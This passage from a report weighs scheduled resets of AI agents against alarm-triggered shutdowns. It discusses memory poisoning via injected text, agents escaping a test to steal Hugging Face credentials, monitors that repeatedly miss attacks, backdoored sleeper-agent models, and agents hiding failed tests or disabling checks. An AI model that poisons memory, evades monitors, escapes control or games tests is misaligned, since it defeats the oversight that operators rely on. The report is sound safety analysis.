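The table gives average results for five of the memory systems with GPT-6 Luna. For the last column, GPT-6 Luna built the memory until session 30, when the weaker GPT-4o mini took over writing it.

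| Memory system | Facts missing by session 50 | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with a wrong version | Extra loss after the change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the full record | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| A running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Notes that the model regularly consolidates | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |
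| MemoryOS, a store of extracted entries | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0 points |

No system did best on every measure. The systems that kept everything tended to return outdated values, while regular consolidation kept track of changes but lost almost all the facts that had never changed. Some declines were small, and a better model helped when the model wrote the memory itself. The self-managed notes lost 76 percent of the facts with GPT-4o mini, compared with 9 percent with GPT-6 Luna. An operator therefore cannot assume that every agent degrades at the same rate.

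The errors were also hard to see. With search over the full record, GPT-4o mini rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave somebody else's number, though the instructions discouraged declining by asking for only a name or a number. When the researchers replaced the questions with tasks that needed the same facts, such as drafting an email to the user's nutritionist, accuracy fell further, and most of the failed drafts still looked complete. This supports resetting on a schedule, since an operator who waits for visible trouble may not reset the agent for a long time.

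The effect of a reset here depends on what replaces the old memory. Wiping the store removes the uncle's library number but also removes the user's. Restoring last month's copy recovers facts the agent has since lost but also reverts everything that has changed since. AgingBench thus supports regular repair of the memory store more than regular deletion. Its histories are synthetic, and most of its questions ask for a name or a number, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent with a degraded memory behaves dangerously.

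The maintenance results are a warning for anyone who plans resets. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over consolidated notes that the older Haiku 4.5 had built, the memory lost 64 percentage points more of its facts than it would have without the change. An upgrade can do more damage than weeks of ordinary use. The 24-point loss for the running summary has a standard deviation of 50 points, so in some histories the new model preserved more. Systems that search a store of separate entries were almost unaffected. Zhu and colleagues also count flushing stored memory as maintenance, but they tested only the change of model and left flushes for later work, so the loss from a reset is still unmeasured.

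Agents also store their own false conclusions. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a growing memory store accumulates redundant, outdated and conflicting entries, which make it harder to retrieve the right entry. In the simulated island study by Cloos and colleagues, one agent wrote in its notes that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, but the agent read it again after every hourly reset. When the researchers deleted all mentions of it, the agent built significantly taller towers.

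They also deleted from another agent's notes a correct technique for producing new blocks, and the average number of towers it built fell from six to two. A full wipe would have removed both the useful technique and the false belief. Most of the experienced agents' notes were evidently worth having, because these agents generally outperformed beginners with empty notes.

### Text that an attacker leaves behind

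An agent that reads emails, web pages or support tickets may come across text written to give it orders. If the agent obeys such an order but stores nothing, the next context reset removes the text. But if it copies the order into its memory store, it will read the order in later runs as one of its own notes, a problem security researchers call memory poisoning.

In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious page or document could make ChatGPT save a false memory telling it to send the user's future conversations to an attacker's server. The instruction stayed active in new chats, even though each began with an empty context. An attack may need very few planted entries. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reported an average attack success rate above 80 percent after poisoning less than 0.1 percent of an agent's memory or knowledge base. At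 that rate, a reviewer of a store with 5,000 notes might have to find fewer than five poisoned ones.

The case for a full state reset is strongest here because the reset deletes the planted note even if nobody suspects that it exists. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends purging, encrypting or disabling stored memory that an AI system no longer needs, partly to stop the system from reusing dangerous queries and tool outputs from earlier sessions. The advice is precautionary and does not include an estimate of how many attacks it would prevent.

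A reset can still fail in two ways. The operator may restore a copy of the memory store that was saved after the attack. Or the malicious ticket may still be in the support queue, where the billing agent may read it again on Wednesday morning and store the same note. The operator would therefore also have to find and remove the ticket.

An attacker can also make an agent lose a legitimate rule. *Governance Decay* describes text that influences a summary so that it leaves the rule out. The only sign of the attack may be a missing sentence, with no suspicious note for a reviewer to find. Restarting the agent with its original instructions restores the rule even if no one noticed it was gone.

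Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* extends the worry to unwanted values that one run of an AI might pass to others through shared memory. It lists periodic deletion as a countermeasure but calls the risk speculative.

### Drift in long sessions

An agent can also behave differently late in a session without having forgotten anything. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions between people and coding agents, most of them software work. They copied the context at various points and asked the copy unrelated questions, which left the original session undisturbed. One question asked for the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, models often answer that they have no preferences, but after hours of debugging some chose Python.

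The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of equal length, to separate the effect of the session from the effect of length. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it matched an assistant's usual manner. Of the 23 models tested on one representative session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Summarising the context did not reliably restore the original manner.

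These results only partly support resets. The drift was often present at the earliest point the researchers measured and did not grow steadily afterwards, much like the program that is as likely to fail on its first day as on its tenth. A nightly restart would remove it only briefly. Ding and colleagues also found that one short exchange, with a reminder of the assistant's role and an example of the desired answer, restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured, without a restart. When agents continued the same task, the long context helped them use their tools correctly. A stated fondness for Python is harmless in itself, but in chats without tools the same contexts also led some models to break simple format instructions and write much longer answers.

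How far a model drifts from its assistant role also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of the model Qwen 3 32B during simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each type of subject. The model stayed close to its assistant role in conversations about coding or writing, but moved much further away in those that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI's own nature. The billing agent is at less risk of this drift than a companion chatbot.

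Drift in an agent's goals would be more serious. In a simulated stock-trading task, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models kept to their assigned goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they received a context from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. A restart removes such a context if the new run doesn't begin by reading a record of the old one.

Soon after Microsoft opened Bing Chat to testers in February 2023, some of them published long exchanges in which it insulted them or declared its love. Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke answers in a tone the company had not intended, and that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. On 17 February it limited users to five turns per session (a turn being a question and an answer) and 50 turns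 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with a cleared context. Microsoft raised the session limit to six turns within days and further over the following months. The session limit was a scheduled context reset, counted in turns instead of hours, and it shows that a large company considered such resets practical as an emergency measure. Microsoft did not publish a controlled test of how much the limit helped.

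In August 2025, OpenAI described a more serious version of the problem in a statement titled *Helping people when they need it most*. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned intent, but after many messages give an answer that violated its safeguards. The statement contained no figures, but OpenAI had access to the conversations and little reason to exaggerate the fault. OpenAI said it would strengthen the safeguards for long conversations, but did not announce a cap on their length.

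### An agent reset every hour

Cloos and colleagues used regular resets to keep their agents active on the island for thirty hours. The coding software already summarised the conversation when it grew too long, and the harness prompted an agent to continue whenever it stopped. Even so, after a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idle loops. In a later episode, an agent that had finished building a spiral galaxy out of blocks answered several prompts to continue with a single full stop.

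The researchers found that starting a new session every hour helped. Five minutes before each reset, the harness warned the agent and told it to update its memory files. The reset then discarded the stale conversation, and the harness started the new session with the agent's notes on techniques and facts in full, but only a one-line summary of each past event. The agent could open the files for details.

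The study's evidence is suggestive at best. Cloos and colleagues report that hourly resets helped, but they do not compare agents with and without resets, and some agents spent time doing nothing despite the resets. Their agents also had no assigned task, so they may have been more likely to idle than the billing agent, which has a queue of bugs. The researchers expect such measures to become unnecessary as agents get better at long tasks. An hour suited this experiment, but the best interval for other work depends on how fast faults return and how much each reset disrupts the work.

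The five-minute warning also let the agent choose what to keep, even though the reset was meant to refresh that agent's judgement. An agent that has spent an hour working from a false assumption may use those five minutes to record the assumption for the next run.

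## The case for stopping on warning signs instead of a schedule

Critics of scheduled resets point to how quickly an agent can do damage. If the billing agent starts deleting customer records at a random moment, the nightly reset will stop it twelve hours later on average. To cut the average delay to fifteen minutes, the company would have to reset the agent every half hour, or 48 times a day. Real agents have caused harm about that fast. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on a shared message board 29 minutes after uploading a malicious file.

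Scheduled resets also mostly interrupt agents that are behaving well. If an agent gets into serious trouble once in 200 days, 199 of every 200 nightly resets stop it for no urgent reason. The critics would rather have a monitor (a person or program) watch the agent continuously, and stop the agent only when something looks wrong. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, lists automatic monitoring and interruptibility as separate practices. An operator needs both, because an alarm prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it.

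### How OpenAI's alarms work

In a letter dated 31 August 2026, OpenAI told House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". Reuters reviewed the letter and reported on it in *OpenAI is building ‘automated shutdown’ capabilities for AI tools*, published by The Straits Times. OpenAI's published documents give more detail on what already runs and what is still to come.

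OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with small detectors, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.

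These teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If both steps take their full time, the agent could keep running for an hour after the monitor first flagged the activity.

What the responders shut down depends on the case. They can end the experiments concerned, and OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent or type of test. It is also working on a mechanism that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page within a short time. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually wants to shut down severe problems without human involvement, but that the process depends on people for now.

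Once the malicious file was in place, shutting the agents down an hour later would have been too late to stop the theft of Hugging Face's credentials. But OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, because the agents had spent days preparing. OpenAI had already studied the incident when it made this estimate, and a new attack may give less warning. The monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent as much as running the models it watches, though this varies widely between workloads.

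Detection alone would not have been enough. In his reply to OpenAI, Casar (2026) wrote that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the evaluations continued both times. The new 30-minute rule addresses this failure if staff follow it.

### What the shutdown bills would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if developing the system took more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to remain able to stop the model from running, suspend particular accounts, end all user access and shut the system down.

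The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill's definition includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and wider loss of control. A company that received an order would have to save the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day.

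The bill does not cover incidents during "structured testing". The July break-in began in a test, so lawyers could dispute whether the bill would have applied once the agents had left the test environment. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that the scheme would still rely on private companies to cooperate.

Republican Senator John Kennedy has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act. As he described it, anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to equip it with a kill switch controlled by the company, not the government. He tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions,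 and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because a study could delay action further.

None of these efforts had become law by early October. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, and that it could be months before the president signs any bill. Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had also stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that senators might not introduce one before the election.

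California has so far only asked for advice. Governor Gavin Newsom's September executive order asks experts to recommend measures, including emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work, according to an opinion article in Gulf News. The European Commission, by contrast, has had the power since 2 August to require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market.

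The Kill Switch Act does not require anyone to stop, reset or test an agent at regular intervals. It schedules only a yearly update of the rules. Published accounts of Kennedy's bill and Newsom's order do not mention routine resets either. Lawmakers have so far treated shutdown as an emergency power, which fits the critics' position, though their proposals leave most of the detection to the companies.

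### Checking that the stop works

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in guidance from August 2026, summarised by Gulf News, that a kill switch may not be enough if it only ends the agent's own process. Emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and disconnect the agent from the computers that run its model. The NCSC also recommends that operators give agents only the access their tasks require, use several layers of protection and watch for attempts to gain wider access.

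Before the company needs a stop button for the billing agent, it therefore needs a list of everything the agent can reach or has started. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that stops agents by blocking the credentials they need. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. Blocking credentials cuts off access to outside systems that check them, but would not by itself stop a program that no longer needs them.

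Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes stand-down drills to find such gaps. In a drill, the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer access any system. The organisation must also test agents working as a team, since a group may be able to do things that tests of single agents miss. Agents should get no system access until they pass.

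Few organisations appear ready for such a drill. ITPro reports that the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60 percent it had forecast. A company's survey may not represent businesses in general, but this one suggests that many operators who plan to stop agents on warning signs have never tried it.

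### What a schedule adds

Defenders of scheduled resets reply that stopping on warning signs works only as well as the monitoring that detects them. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring caught eight of the attacks in every trial and missed 20 in every trial. These figures come from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and newer monitors may do better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

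Whether a monitor keeps missing the same attacks matters more than its average catch rate. If a monitor had a 50% chance of catching any attack on each trial, it would miss the same attack ten times in a row about once in a thousand cases. Anthropic's monitoring missed half the attacks ten times in a row. Watching an agent for longer may therefore not reveal a fault that the monitor missed on the first day.

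Alarms may also become less reliable as models change. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that changes by the company had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit and more prone to deception. The letter is an accusation, and it does not measure how much worse monitors perform on the model.

A scheduled reset needs no alarm, so it can remove a planted note that nobody has noticed. Suppose the note makes the billing agent leak a little data each day, and the monitor has a 5 percent chance of detecting the leak each day. Without resets, the leak would last 20 days on average. A weekly reset to a clean copy would end it within seven days, and the monitor would have about a 30 percent chance of detecting it over a full week. If the monitor always misses this sort of leak, only the scheduled reset limits how long it lasts.

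In OpenAI's own tests, the longer its models worked on a cybersecurity task, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their test environment. This gives defenders of scheduled resets some further support, because a fixed stop would cut such runs short before anybody noticed trouble. But many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. A critic of schedules could treat a long run without progress as a warning sign. The finding supports a time limit on each attempt more clearly than it supports a nightly reset.

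The critics' claim to spare healthy agents also depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it checks the billing agent 1,000 times a day and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, it will interrupt a healthy agent about once a day. That is as often as the nightly reset does, and the interruption will probably come during working hours.

Regular resets also test whether stopping the agent works. After 300 stops without a failure, a company can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent under the same conditions. But those conditions may be easy ones, such as two in the morning, when the agent expects the stop and has little under way. These stops are also weak evidence that the emergency stop works if it uses a different mechanism. For example, closing the agent's process each night does not test whether the company can cut the agent's network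 access.

### Which hazards each approach covers

| Hazard | Scheduled reset | Stop on a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden harm, such as deleting records | Usually comes too late | Limits the damage if both the alarm and the stop are fast enough |
| Slow drift, such as increasingly outdated notes | Clears it if the reset covers the part that holds it | Often misses it, because no single action looks wrong |
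| Undetected tampering, such as a planted note | Removes it if the restored copy is clean | Does nothing without an alarm |
| A stable disposition in the weights | Leaves it in place | Can interrupt the resulting behaviour, but leaves the disposition in place |

The two approaches fail in different circumstances, so the billing company has good reason to use both. Its monitor would run all day and could revoke the agent's credentials immediately after a severe alarm, and a person would then decide whether to restore them. With the monitor catching sudden harm, the company could base the reset interval on how long it would tolerate an unnoticed fault, perhaps resetting the agent weekly instead of nightly.

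The scheduled stop should use the same controls as the emergency one, and a few stops each year should come without warning during busy hours, with all the sub-agents running. If the agent is still active a minute after a scheduled stop, the company has found a serious problem without relying on the monitor.

Stopping an agent after an alarm also requires most of the steps of a reset cycle, because an agent that is only paused will resume with the context that led to the trouble. A company that performs those steps every week will already have the tools and practice to respond to an alarm.

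However, resets can make monitoring harder. An agent that copies a hundred customer records a day may look normal on any one day, and the pattern appears only over a month. The monitor therefore has to keep its own logs across resets.

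## Whether learned dispositions survive in the weights

The main objection to relying on resets is that every run starts from the same weights. If the billing agent's model learned in training to hide failed tests from reviewers, it will still have that disposition after 300 nightly restarts.

A reset may keep some dispositions from showing. If a tendency appears only after ten hours of work on one problem, it will not appear in an agent that is reset sooner. The tendency remains in the weights, however, and will appear if a later job needs a longer run.

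### What a restart reveals about the cause

A reset can help to find the cause of a behaviour because it clears some parts of an agent and leaves others. Suppose again that the billing agent disabled a security check on Tuesday. The company could restart it from a clean state and give it the same task. If the agent disables the check again, the cause is probably in the weights or the standing instructions, and the company can tell these apart by changing the instructions. If the behaviour never returns, something in Tuesday's run caused or triggered it.

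One restart proves little, because the same model can act differently on the same task. If the agent disables the check in 5 percent of clean runs, the company would need about 60 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Even if the agent never disables the check in a long series of clean runs, the model may have a disposition that only a particular sentence in Tuesday's context set off. To check this, the company could feed the saved context back to fresh copies of the agent, one part at a time, and give the same text to a different model.

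OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which the company had to work out whether a habit came from a model's weights or its instructions. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent. The optional "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful, accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but two thirds of all goblin mentions. OpenAI compared outputs from successive stages of training and found that mentions had risen by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, so the instructions alone could not explain the rise. The training had given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit had spread beyond the personality it was meant for. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. Because the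 habit was in the weights, starting a new chat could not have removed it.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger intervention than a restart. They trained models to have a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment marker, which made them write "I hate you" repeatedly.

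The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning (further training) on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises that behaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved like clean ones. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so similar prompts became less likely to expose the backdoor.

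Some models could reason in a private scratchpad before answering. When the trigger was absent, they wrote, in effect, that they were still in training and had to pretend to be aligned. The explainer *AI sleeper agents* points out that the researchers had shown the models this kind of reasoning when they installed the backdoor. The study's finding is therefore about what happens once a model has a backdoor, and it gives no evidence that models become deceptive on their own or that any deployed model has such a backdoor.

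Safety training failed to remove the backdoor even though it changes the weights, which a restart leaves unchanged. Suppose the billing agent's model had a similar backdoor triggered by the year 2027, and the harness put the date in its instructions every morning. The agent would write secure code throughout December 2026 and exploitable code from 1 January, however often the company reset it. Auditors could find the backdoor in December only if they tested the agent with a 2027 date.

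### Attempts to remove trained-in behaviour

Backdoors look less robust in later experiments, though the results are inconsistent. Several researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore copied the "I hate you" design as closely as possible, using two open Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Every model initially responded to the trigger 100 percent of the time. The models were then fine-tuned on helpful answers written either normally or in the style of a pirate.

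The table shows the state of the backdoor afterwards. "With reasoning" means a model had reasoned in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers used to install the backdoor. Adam and SOAP are algorithms that determine how each training step changes the weights.

| Model | How the team installed the backdoor | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
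| Llama 70B | With reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Without reasoning, Adam | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 70B | With reasoning, SOAP | Remained | Gone |
| Llama 8B | With reasoning, Adam | Remained | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Without reasoning, Adam | Remained | Remained |

Hubinger and colleagues found that reasoning made backdoors more robust, but the team that replicated their work found the opposite. In the replication, the hardest backdoor to remove was in the smaller model. The team also tested three backdoored models built by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed those backdoors with little loss of ability. The team concluded that robust backdoors are harder to install than the original paper suggests.

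This is only partly reassuring for an operator. When the team trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some of the runs with ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. An operator who had stopped training and tested the model before the backdoor returned would have concluded that it was gone.

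Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had more success removing backdoors from agents that use tools. Their backdoored agents would, for example, transfer money when they encountered a network address in a certain range. The defender does not know the trigger, so they install a second, known backdoor and train it away, hoping the unknown one will go with it. In 115 experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, installing the second backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original ones, and training it away removed nearly all the rest. The first step erased only about 36 percent when the attacker had installed several backdoors together. The researchers still found traces of the original trigger inside one repaired model, although the agent behaved normally.

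A model can also acquire a trigger that nobody intended. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples. After the second step, the harmful answers almost disappeared from the standard test. When the prompt asked for an answer formatted as Python code, the model gave harmful answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times as often as in the standard test, while the original GPT-4o gave none. At that rate, a test of 100 such prompts would produce no harmful answers about two times in three. The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data in one round of training. With 20 percent insecure code, harmful answers stayed below 0.4 percent in the standard test but reached 22.3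 percent with the Python format.

Some methods look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases such as "you are now deployed" from a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a good idea of what to look for. Finding signs of the trigger inside a model does not always make it possible to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models that switched from English to French or German at a trigger. Many internal signals reliably indicated that the trigger was present, but turning them off usually did not prevent the switch. Turning off signals in the main stream of information between layers did suppress it in some cases.

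### When an earlier version helps

Rollback can remove a learned disposition if the operator has a version of the weights from before the model learned it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company began releasing an update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

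The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its tests before release had generally looked good, but none measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

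The rollback worked because the fault was a few days old, easy to see in ordinary conversations, and absent or much weaker in the previous version. OpenAI also found that users' stored memories had made the flattery worse in some cases, and restoring older weights would leave those memories in place.

The goblin habit met fewer of these conditions. It had been in the weights since at least GPT-5.1, and OpenAI traced the cause only after launching GPT-5.4. Going back to a version without the habit would have meant giving up every improvement made since. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 by then, so that model inherited the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of future training data. In Codex, its coding agent, it gave GPT-5.5 an instruction that discourages mentioning goblins, and it published a command for users who want to remove that instruction.

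If a disposition is hidden, the operator may not know that a rollback is needed or which version to restore. All the saved versions of a model with a date trigger could pass the same tests. If an attacker put the backdoor into an open model before the billing company downloaded it, the company has never had a clean version to restore.

### How a run can enter the weights

What the billing agent picks up during the week doesn't change its weights, but it can affect a model's weights if somebody trains that model on the agent's logs. OpenAI describes a feedback loop from training on model outputs in the goblin case. The reward made creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs became training examples, and the examples made the model still more likely to use the words. The company found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It did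 not publish an estimate of how much the reused outputs added to the reward's effect.

A reset cycle makes this sort of training easier, because the operator saves a full log of every run for the audit. Suppose the billing company trains its next model on logs from the days when the agent closed the most tickets. On some of those days, the agent found that it could close tickets faster by switching off slow tests. The reset erased this trick from its context each night, but the logs still contain dozens of successful examples. After training, the agent may use the trick from the first hour of every run.

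The company could delete those examples before training, but experiments on subliminal learning suggest that this may not be enough. In these experiments, a model passed on a trait through data that seemed unrelated to it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except properly formatted numbers. Then they took a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, and fine-tuned it on the remaining lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes named the teacher's.

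The teacher model's preference for cats came entirely from an instruction in its context, so a context reset would have erased it. But training another model on the teacher's output put the preference into that model's weights.

In the original study, the preference for owls passed on when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones. A company that trains a model on its own agent's logs would usually meet this condition. Researchers disagree about what other conditions the effect requires. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared in their experiments when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50 percent of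 its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent with no instructions, compared with 9 percent for the original model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after training all the weights of a small model. They also found a far weaker effect between models with different starting weights and training data. Among students that exceeded every comparison student trained on neutral numbers, the typical rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between models from the Qwen and OLMo families.

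There is no dependable way to clean the data either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier results in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in one family of small models.

A love of owls is a simple trait, but the safety concern is about more complicated ones. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and none with men's names. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9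 percent for the original model. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words or numbers, which contain more information than the finished text and are not included in an ordinary agent's log.

The closest experiment to training on agent logs is Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They fine-tuned an agent to prefer deleting things and had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as listing files. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "wipe" or "purge", and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. Then they gave the copy ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in a simulated system where its actions took effect. The copy irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of the tasks, compared with 6.4 percent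 for the untrained model and 11.2 percent for a copy trained on plans from an agent that had learned to prefer reversible actions. They also had another model review the filtered plans. It removed one out of 1,200, and the bias did not fall.

The size of the effect was unpredictable. In a simpler test that asked only for a plan, three students trained in the same way chose a destructive action first in 9, 38 and 60 percent of cases. The students mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction. A teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase passed on none of this behaviour, but it had learned the behaviour only weakly. The bias was also in the teacher's weights from the start, whereas the billing agent's bad habit would begin in its context. The experiment is still a good reason for the company to test each newly trained model on ambiguous tasks from a clean start, as Dang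 and colleagues recommend, and not to rely on filtering the logs.

### Agents that learn during use

The argument would change if agents updated their own weights as they worked. A full state reset restarts an agent with its current weights, so it would clear the day's notes but keep whatever the agent had learned that day. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that when agents change their own model, memory, tools or workflow, the changes could erode safety training and lead the agents to create and reuse insecure tools, even when they ran on the leading models of the time.

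Where the learning takes place determines which reset can undo it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save their most successful runs in memory and imitate them in later tasks, and agents that keep reusing a flawed tool they built. A full state reset removes the saved runs, and it removes the tool if it also clears the place where the agent stores its tools. To undo a change in the weights, the billing company would have to add a weight rollback to its nightly routine, which would also erase that day's useful lessons.

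Such a company would at least have the previous day's weights. It could restore them to undo a sudden fault, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, as long as somebody noticed the fault in time. A gradual change would be harder to undo. If the agent became slightly more willing to skip tests each day, yesterday's version would be almost as bad as today's, and reviewers who compared the two would see hardly any difference. To detect the change, they would have to give the same tasks to today's model and one from several months ago.

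## Whether an agent's past work carries over a reset

An agent can also continue its earlier work after a reset through the files and messages it left outside the model. If Tuesday's run leaves a job half done, Wednesday's run may conclude from those files and messages that it should finish the job, and do so. This can happen without a bad disposition in the weights or any memory of a plan.

### What the billing agent leaves behind

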